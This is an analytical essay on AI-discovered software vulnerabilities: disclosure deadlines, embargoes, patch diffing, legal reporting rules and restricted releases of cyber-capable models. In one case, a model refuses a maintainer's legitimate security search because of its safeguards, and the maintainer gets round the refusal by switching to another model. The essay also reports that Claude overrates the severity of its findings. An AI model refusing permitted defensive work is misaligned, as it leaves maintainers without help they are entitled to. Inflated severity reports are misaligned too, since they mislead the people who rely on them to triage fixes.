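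OpenAI has not committed to a strict timeline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only once the vendor or maintainer has agreed. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, it can't reach the vendor, the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or the law or the public interest requires it. It may also pass a report to government agencies or national emergency teams without the vendor's consent.

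Suppose a company finds a critical flaw in February 2027 and the maintainer patches it on day 20. Anthropic would normally publish the full details around day 50, and Project Zero on day 60. OpenAI would publish when the maintainer agreed. If no patch ever came, Anthropic's rule would lead to publication on day 30, Project Zero's on day 60, and OpenAI's at some point after it concluded that the maintainer was not trying hard enough. OpenAI's approach is easier on a volunteer maintainer facing a difficult repair. But it resembles the arrangement Google gave up because repairs were so slow, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is following it.

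A written deadline also has little effect if the finder ignores it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had left ten findings unpublished past its own 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach the limit within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it still had overdue reports of serious flaws. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and said it would publish after that. The extension was considerate, but maintainers who have seen one deadline slip may not take the next one seriously.

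The delay is probably due to the load on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Some of the rest were recent, and others may have been patched without Anthropic knowing. Even so, strictly enforcing deadlines could reveal far more unfixed flaws to attackers than Project Zero ever did.

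Both companies use human reviewers to reduce this load. Anthropic says a human security researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports. It labels findings that came from AI, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also offers maintainers a free scanning service that sends them findings directly, and it doesn't apply the new deadlines to findings that no human has reviewed.

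At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews each automated finding before it goes out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, follows the same practice, and that its first five-day sprint found hundreds of issues and led projects to accept dozens of patches. Ready-made patches probably help maintainers more than validation alone, since a correct report still leaves them to write the fix. Maintainers still have to check that a patch written by a stranger or a model is safe to accept.

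### OpenAI's five stages

A deadline between one finder and one vendor works less well for a component that thousands of products share. If only PHP's maintainers know about a flaw, web hosts and makers of other software can't prepare. In October 2026, after two months of work on the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a process for such cases. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the process in five stages.

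The maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and write a patch, and they use the best available models to look for similar flaws and ways around the patch. In the second stage they give some affected organisations a head start. A distributor might adapt the patch for an older version, for example, while a security company prepares filters to block attacks. The third stage brings in governments, which for PHP included offices in the White House, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners. In the fourth stage, once the patch and the publication date are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. In the fifth stage, after the patch is released, those involved publish guidance and help owners install the patch.

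The maintainers decide who gets early notice. OpenAI suggests they consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient should get only what its job requires. One might receive signs of an attack to look for in its records, while another might receive a working exploit. The group should reconsider the disclosure date if attackers start using the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals the flaw, or if slow repairs are increasing the risk.

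Project Zero has long been sceptical of telling third parties about flaws under embargo. It usually declines requests to do so because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. That is a strong reason to tell only the company when a flaw affects one company's product. But with software as widely used as PHP, telling only its maintainers would have left web hosts and security companies to start work on the same day as attackers.

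OpenAI did not set the embargo's length, but asked maintainers and operators how long it should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. It also asked how to repair old versions that no longer get updates, and whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

The next big test came within a month, when Calif, the firm behind one of the PHP discoveries, found a serious flaw in OpenJDK, the free version of the programming language Java. An attacker could use it to take over some servers without a password. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a Calif researcher found the flaw in about an hour with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) adds that the first working exploit took two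 more hours and the whole job cost less than $200.

TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Calif notified Oracle, which maintains Java, in October. Calif then worked with government agencies in Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon helped to organise the repairs.

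Oracle released its patch on Tuesday 17 November, and Calif published its findings the same day. That evening, CISA told organisations to patch immediately. The patch came 17 to 47 days after Calif's report, depending on when in October the report arrived. It was well within the old 90-day deadline but may or may not have met a 30-day one. The embargo did not fully hold, because The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today* (2026) carried an unconfirmed report of the flaw before the patch was out.

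Calif held back exploits for particular products until users had a chance to upgrade, but this gave them very little extra time. Condon (2026) wrote in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* that VulnCheck's paying customers could get a full exploit by six o'clock that evening. Those customers may well have been defenders testing their own systems, but the speed suggests that skilled attackers didn't need Calif's version either. Condon also thought that the flaw would be hard to exploit widely and had received too much publicity. Two days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that there had been attempted attacks but no confirmed successes. Cisco, Red Hat and other companies whose products include Java were still working on their own fixes.

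Coordinated disclosure seems to have worked reasonably well here. A patch was available on the day the details came out, and nobody had confirmed a successful attack before then. However, the disclosure involved a chain of vendors, and Oracle's patch ended the embargo for all of them, including those that weren't ready, a problem that a deadline for Oracle alone can't solve.

### Who must be told by law

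In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties.

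The Act applies this duty only where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer can therefore keep an unexploited flaw under embargo without telling the authorities. In the Java case, the failed attempts that Kovacs described would probably not have triggered the duty. While the EU was drafting the law, dozens of security experts objected that it would give many government bodies lists of unpatched flaws, which spies and criminals would want to steal. The final version lets the national team delay sending a report to other countries in some circumstances.

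China's rule covers many more flaws. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited the flaws. The rule also restricts publication before a patch and forbids passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java component. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

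The Chinese state may use such reports for attack as well as defence. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped hacking groups based in China make growing use of unknown flaws. This is hard to confirm from outside, but it matters for a process like OpenAI's. If the early group includes a company that has to report to the ministry, the finder is in effect giving a government two days' notice and hoping it will use the knowledge only for defence.

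Under the vulnerabilities equities process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, US agencies submit software flaws they discover or acquire to a board of officials from several departments. The board weighs each flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations against the danger to American companies, the public and allies, then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for the time being. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board is supposed to review the case each year. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it did not say how many it kept secret.

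The best-known example of the danger of keeping software flaws secret is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the National Security Agency reportedly used for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many computer owners hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals.

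Faster rediscovery makes this kind of secrecy harder to defend. At the slow rate in the model above, attackers have a 63% chance of finding a flaw during the year between two reviews, and at the fast rate they almost certainly will. An agency may still decide that the intelligence is worth the danger, but yearly reviews look much too infrequent if AI tools are bringing the rate anywhere near one a month.

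### When the repair takes years

Disclosure deadlines suit flaws that a vendor can repair in weeks, but replacing a broken cipher can take many years. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST proposed to continue allowing today's common public-key methods, which future quantum computers could break, through 2035. A cipher that failed without warning would presumably be replaced faster, but probably not within 30 days.

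Current policies handle such cases as exceptions. Anthropic says that flaws requiring changes to a technical standard can't always be fixed in 30 or 45 days, and that it will agree on a schedule with the vendor. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor design, but by mid-2025 it had extended only 10 of its 2,103 deadlines.

Cryptographers have handled earlier breaks in several ways. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium published a complete break of SIKE, a proposed cipher that NIST was considering, without any embargo. Since hardly anyone relied on SIKE yet, publication did little harm and stopped people from adopting it. In 2021 the Dutch company Midnight Blue found serious weaknesses in the encryption of TETRA, a radio system used by police and other emergency services. It kept them private for about a year and a half while manufacturers and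 users prepared.

In 2017 Google and the Dutch research institute CWI applied the 90-day norm to SHA-1, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a file. They made two different files with the same fingerprint, a technique that would let someone swap one document for another, and held back the code for 90 days. NIST later gave US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. Ninety days was therefore far too short for everyone to replace it, but the short deadline did limited damage because researchers had been warning about SHA-1 since 2005 and the attack needed an enormous amount of computing.

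Users of a cipher in daily use would have neither of those protections against a break that takes little computation. Suppose replacing the cipher takes ten years and attackers would also need ten years, on average, to find the break. The exposure model then gives a 63% chance that they find it before the replacement is complete, and an expected 3.7 years of secret exposure. Publishing the method on day 30 would expose users for almost the whole ten years. Waiting is better by this measure, but keeping the break secret for a decade is unrealistic because thousands of people would have to replace the cipher and would want to know why.

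The finder could announce the break without revealing the method, and show that it is real by decrypting test messages chosen by independent experts. Standards bodies would then have, say, 90 days to name a replacement and tell system owners to start switching. The method would stay private until the most important systems had switched. The warning would encourage others to look for the break, which may be a serious problem if AI models can find it quickly. But owners need to start early, because switching later won't protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

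## Hints and patches that give the flaw away

An embargo can fail even if everyone involved keeps quiet. To protect users, maintainers have to change the software, and anyone who compares the new version with the old one can see what they changed. Even a vague rumour can lead a capable AI agent to the flaw by giving it a place to start looking. In the exposure model above, attackers find a flaw at a steady rate, but a patch or a rumour can suddenly increase that rate.

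### Why a small clue helps so much

A patch usually changes a few lines of a large program. Someone comparing the old and new versions can focus on those lines and work out why the maintainers changed them. People did this long before AI, even with programs whose source code was secret, but it took skill and patience. AI agents can now do much of that work.

Many open-source projects review changes in public, so the corrected code may be visible for a week or two before a new version is ready. Attackers can then study the fix before most users can install it.

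Even from a rumour, an attacker learns that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent can search a whole program for $10,000, and that one program in 20 has a serious flaw the agent would find. An attacker who picks programs at random will spend an average of $200,000 per flaw. If a rumour confirms that a particular program has a flaw and narrows the search to 1% of the code, the cost falls to $100.

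In Bostrom's terms, confirming that a flaw exists works like an idea hazard, and narrowing the search is an attention hazard. A rumour helps attackers less once searching is cheap, because an attacker who can afford to search every program doesn't need a tip. Rumours therefore matter most while AI agents are good enough to follow a lead but too expensive or unreliable to search everything.

### Madhavapeddy's case

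Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge, helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml component for web servers. Someone found the flaw using Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the report reached him privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy pointed an agent at the affected code and told it what general type of mistake to look for. Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which found several related problems. His agent also took under a minute to write an exploit and try it on a server he was running locally, before he had made the patch public.

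He then posted the correction on a public site for other programmers to check, a process that normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He released the patched version on 22 August 2026.

Madhavapeddy concluded that embargoes no longer give open-source projects extra time. In a post the next day, he added that the fix now matters less than the knowledge that a flaw exists. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that discovery at this speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes, and that the projects need new procedures. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted both men approvingly.

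This single example shows that an agent can get from a rough description to an exploit very quickly, but not how often that would work. Madhavapeddy had already received the report, so his hint was probably better than a rumour an outsider might overhear. He also didn't describe running an agent on the same code without the hint, which would have shown how much the hint added.

The requests to his website are evidence about public patches rather than rumours, because the correction was already online. They are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because automated scanners try common attacks on websites all the time and the timing could be a coincidence. A count of similar requests from the weeks before would help show whether it was.

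An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites did include a comparison. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description and one (7%) when it did not. But a published description contains more than a rumour, and newer agents presumably manage much better without a description.

Madhavapeddy also points to attacks that followed soon after public advisories. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, it took 20 hours.

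His argument is weaker when he cites a "mean time to exploit" of minus seven days. The figure comes from Google's security firm Mandiant, which drew on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, according to Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It*. A negative average means that attackers often exploited a flaw before any patch existed, and in those cases the patch cannot have given the flaw away. But the average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit two flaws ten days after their patches and a third 41 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days.

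The PHP flaws show that a private embargo can still give maintainers time to prepare a fix. According to a timeline that Willison reproduced, Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August and PHP's maintainers released patches 58 days later. The first known attack attempts came on day 54. Nobody has publicly explained whether the attackers heard about the flaws or found them independently. Madhavapeddy's conclusion is therefore persuasive for projects that write their fixes in public, but too broad for those that can keep the work private.

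### What Google found

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group looked for the same pattern in data from January 2025 to August 2026. It separates zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, from n-days, which already have a public disclosure and a patch that can reveal the flaw to attackers.

The number of flaws disclosed each month roughly doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed this year. That share may rise as attackers exploit the newer ones.

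Exploitation also increased. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month so far in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, although August alone had 22. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's researchers as saying "It is possible" that attackers are using AI to analyse patches, announcements and sample exploits. Their caution is justified, because attackers also had nearly twice as many disclosed flaws to choose from each month. That alone could account for a doubling of n-day attacks, though not quite for a near tripling. The numbers are also small, with roughly 30 n-days in all of 2025 and 50 in the first eight months of 2026. The data are consistent with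 patches giving flaws away faster than they used to, but don't prove it.

The best-known result is that half of the flaws Google classed as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. On Google's risk scale, 58% of these probably AI-found flaws were medium risk and 39% were low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

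Google thinks much of the difference comes from researchers pointing their agents at critical systems, so it doesn't mean that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous flaws. Public records also undercount AI's discoveries, because they have no standard label for flaws found by AI and because cloud companies often fix their own services without publishing anything.

Google's main example of a fast attack involves a flaw that Hacktron's AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. An owner who installed updates monthly could easily have been too late. But this is one flaw, and Google called attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

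### A hundred thousand flaws

By the afternoon of 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws disclosed in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *100.000 CVEs* that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for all of 2026.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI is behind most of the increase. Little of it comes directly from Anthropic, since VulnCheck attributed only 442 of the year's disclosures to the company. Many other researchers and firms are searching code with AI tools.

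The total counts the flaws people have found and published, so it can rise without software getting any worse. Most of these flaws would have been there anyway, and finding them is the first step towards removing them. But each disclosure can also help attackers, and someone has to write, test and install each patch.

This affects volunteer projects most. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three quarters contained something worth examining, so he couldn't ignore them. Getting an official number for a flaw used to take two or three days and now takes three or four weeks, and he has had to publish fixes without one.

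Large companies have more staff but also more software. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a then-record 622 flaws in its main monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Claude Mythos. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued more than 1,200 fixes for November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

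Not every patch is equally urgent. If a company has 1,000 patches to install, and a hypothetical 1% of patches cause an outage when staff install them in a hurry, rushing all of them would cause about ten outages. Attackers would use only two or three of the 1,000 flaws anywhere at Google's exploitation rate, or about 14 at VulnCheck's rate of about 1.4%. Either figure supports Cornelißen's advice to patch according to risk instead of a general severity score. But staff have to guess which flaws attackers will choose, and a bad guess can do much more harm than an outage.

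### What caused the November outages

The earlier outages drew public attention to this drawback. Kuo (2026) adds in *Patch Me If You Can* that several other large banks and United Airlines had trouble in the same days. Microsoft's email failed for users in more than 70 countries, and the US aviation regulator stopped flights nationwide.

There is some evidence that hurried patches contributed to the US outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, wrote that banks and the National Security Agency had reportedly traced their failures to fixes for flaws found by AI. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that some of the patches companies were rushing to install had caused system failures. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption.

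The public explanations were vaguer. Kuo's list of them includes a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Upgrades and releases may contain urgent security fixes, but companies also make them for many other reasons.

Rushed patches therefore probably caused some of these outages, but nobody has established that they caused all of them. It is also unclear whether patching made outages more common than usual, since large companies have outages in ordinary weeks too. The general warning from former security officials in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) is easier to accept. They warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime if staff aren't careful.

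### Ways to give attackers less time

A reader of Schneier's blog summarised Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous releases and temporary filters that block attacks. Other proposals include releasing patches everywhere at once and publishing fewer details. All these measures protect users at different points, and most make something else harder.

With private builds, maintainers write and test a patch privately, then publish the corrected code and the installable program together. This would have prevented the ten-minute problem in Madhavapeddy's case. But he posted his patch publicly so that more people would check it, and a small project may not have enough trusted reviewers to do that privately. Private builds also stop helping on release day, when attackers can compare the old and new versions.

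The calendar company Cal.com went further and closed its source code altogether, citing the security risk from AI, according to Corbridge's *Update #47*. Eden (2026), in *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?*, argues that this achieves little for existing projects, because AI companies, archives and hobbyists already have copies. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that only one organisation can find and fix flaws in closed code, while attackers with AI are getting better at finding them from outside. Closing the code still makes new changes harder to read, but that probably isn't worth losing outside help.

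Simultaneous release would help when many products share a component. If Oracle and the companies that build on Java had all released their fixes on the same day, attackers would have had fewer unpatched products to aim at. But the embargo would last longer, since everyone would have to wait for the slowest company, and more people would know about the flaw. If a rumour is enough for an attacker, one of those people could do damage by asking a careless question on a public mailing list, even without leaking any technical details.

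Automatic updates shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation. Madhavapeddy notes that Google has built a system of small, frequent updates for its Chrome browser so that fixes reach users quickly. OCaml's maintainers can't do the same because they don't control the computers that run their software. Automatic updates can also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A vendor can limit the damage by sending an update to a few customers first, but attackers may then get the patch before most customers do.

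Publishing fewer details slows attackers down less than it used to. Fang's experiment suggests that descriptions of flaws helped AI agents a lot in 2024, so withholding them should be of some use. But anyone with the patch can reconstruct much of what the advisory leaves out, and a system owner who sees only a vague warning can't tell how urgently to install the patch. Even a short notice can be risky before a patch exists. Project Zero's early announcements name the affected product, which reveals little about a flaw in a large operating system but more about one in a component with a few thousand lines of code.

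Temporary mitigations include switching off a faulty feature and filtering out suspicious requests before they reach a server. A company that handles traffic for many websites can protect them all at once, which is why Cloudflare's involvement was useful in the PHP case. This gives website owners more time to test the real patch. But filters may miss variations of an attack or block legitimate visitors, and an attacker who sees a filter's rules can learn about the flaw from them.

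A project that can write fixes privately and control its own updates should probably do both, and use filters to protect customers who are slow to install the fixes. Volunteers who maintain a shared component have fewer options, and giving them more help with testing and releasing patches would probably do more good than stricter secrecy.

### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Bruce Schneier has long expected automated searches for flaws to benefit defenders most. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that programmers would eventually use such tools to remove flaws before releasing their software, but warned that attackers would first use them on existing programs. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google, deSouza (2026) also expects a risky transition, after which code will be harder to exploit than ever.

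The case for this view is that a vendor can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. A repair also helps every user who installs it and makes attackers' work on that flaw worthless. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and its developers stop adding new ones, defenders will eventually fix them all.

A commenter on Schneier's blog asked how long a project would have to work only on security before AI models stopped finding flaws faster than its maintainers could repair them. Nobody knows the answer. If it is one to three years, a temporary surge of money and staff might be enough, but if there is no foreseeable end, projects need a different plan. Developers are also writing new code faster with AI, and some of it will have new flaws. Another commenter thought AI helped attackers and defenders equally, which would leave attackers with their old advantage of needing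 only one weakness.

The optimistic argument is weakest for equipment that nobody can update, such as old routers, medical devices and factory controllers. Google's researchers found that 14% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2026 were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, and Totolink, a maker of router software, was among the biggest sources of new disclosures. Many such devices do get patches, but manufacturers often reuse code and stop supporting older models, so attackers can use a patch for a new router to learn how to break into an old one that will never receive it.

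## Giving defenders a powerful model first

Automated searches may eventually favour defenders, but attackers could do a lot of damage before then. To prevent some of it, an AI company can make a restricted release, giving a new model to selected users before, or instead of, the public. An embargo covers one flaw and ends on a date the finder can set, whereas a restricted release holds back the ability to find flaws, possibly thousands of them in programs the company has never examined. It stops working when attackers get an equally good model elsewhere, and the company can't control when that happens.

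OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but there was no flaw to patch. The approach is better suited to software vulnerabilities, because defenders can use the time to fix them.

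### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of unknown flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was giving access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, which they could use to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

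In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of these organisations work in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access.

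The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic withheld most of the details to protect users, so outsiders can't check the total.

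More is public about the open-source flaws Anthropic has found itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so not all need a patch. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including 3,225 that the outside firms had not checked first. Only about one in eight of the 5,087 had a known patch.

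Claude also seems to overstate how serious its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also noticed that Anthropic counted 421 patches in its summary but 202 in its detailed list. He recalls that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong. Five findings from one project are weak evidence about the other 680 or so. Still, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, and Anthropic itself calls the number of patches more reliable.

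### OpenAI's vetted users and Anthropic's two versions

OpenAI planned to admit far more people. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security workers who pass identity checks, and committed $10 million in credits for defensive research. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was shifting from restricting what its models can do to checking who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

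OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals when they analysed malware or checked a patch. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

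In August OpenAI reorganised the higher levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users its general models with fewer safeguards, and Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of an internal set of advanced security requests, the Blue version completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. These differences reflect how often each version refuses more than how skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at some specialised tasks, but worse on one test of finding flaws and reporting them well.

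Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement on 9 June, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. If its safety classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing participants could use it. A US export order temporarily suspended access to both that month. In October Anthropic opened three levels of vetted access to security professionals and moved the Glasswing participants into one of them.

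Splitting a model this way gives the public its benefits sooner, but the restriction then depends on classifiers rather than on who has an account. Attackers had to get into a partner's account to use Mythos Preview, whereas they can open their own account with Fable and try to get past the classifiers. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak has something close to the restricted model.

### Three conditions for a useful head start

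Giving selected defenders a powerful model first protects people only if those defenders use it to fix flaws and the patches reach users before attackers have an equally good model.

There is good evidence that defenders use these models. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, and companies that own their code can also repair it quickly. Claude Security, a scanning product, helped business customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. However, it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, so defenders can do a lot of useful work without a restricted model.

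Restricting Mythos Preview kept attackers from using it to find the hardest flaws for a while, but they could still find easier ones with public models. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos Preview was ahead at first, as the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

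That advantage was unlikely to last. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. On 3 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra came with safeguards, so attackers did not automatically gain its full abilities. But the UK institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, which would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and December 2026.

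The head start for Astra itself was shorter. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that organisations in the Daybreak programme would get the model first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. In a few days, defenders can start looking for vulnerabilities but hardly have time to patch the ones they find.

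The condition about patches is the weakest. From 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic's open-source reports rose from 1,596 to 5,087 and known patches from 97 to 629, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released about three patches a day over those 164 days. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the rest, even with no new reports. This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic misses some patches and some findings don't need one. But a patch counts as soon as the project releases it, when many users may still be running the old version.

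Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably left out the many flaws still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Java flaw of November is another bad sign, because Calif found it months after Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Glasswing has probably worked well for organisations that can search, repair and update their own software. Mozilla, for example, can send a new version of its browser to most users within days. The benefit is much smaller for a volunteer project whose code other companies build into their products, since each of those companies has to release its own update.

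### Who gets access

With a restricted release, private companies decide who gets protection first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access presumably lets a security firm sell a better service than rivals without it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) adds that Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined in June, which makes its choices hard to judge.

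Somebody has to choose which defenders get access, though, and attackers could use a full list of them to decide whose accounts to steal. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion. It has also suggested that an independent body including companies and governments might be ideal for running this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, and it would have no customers of its own to favour.

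The original selection favoured large American organisations, since all 11 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. A hospital in another country still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in widely used software, because everyone gets the patch. But this doesn't help with a program that the hospital wrote itself, or with a local supplier's product that no partner has examined. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

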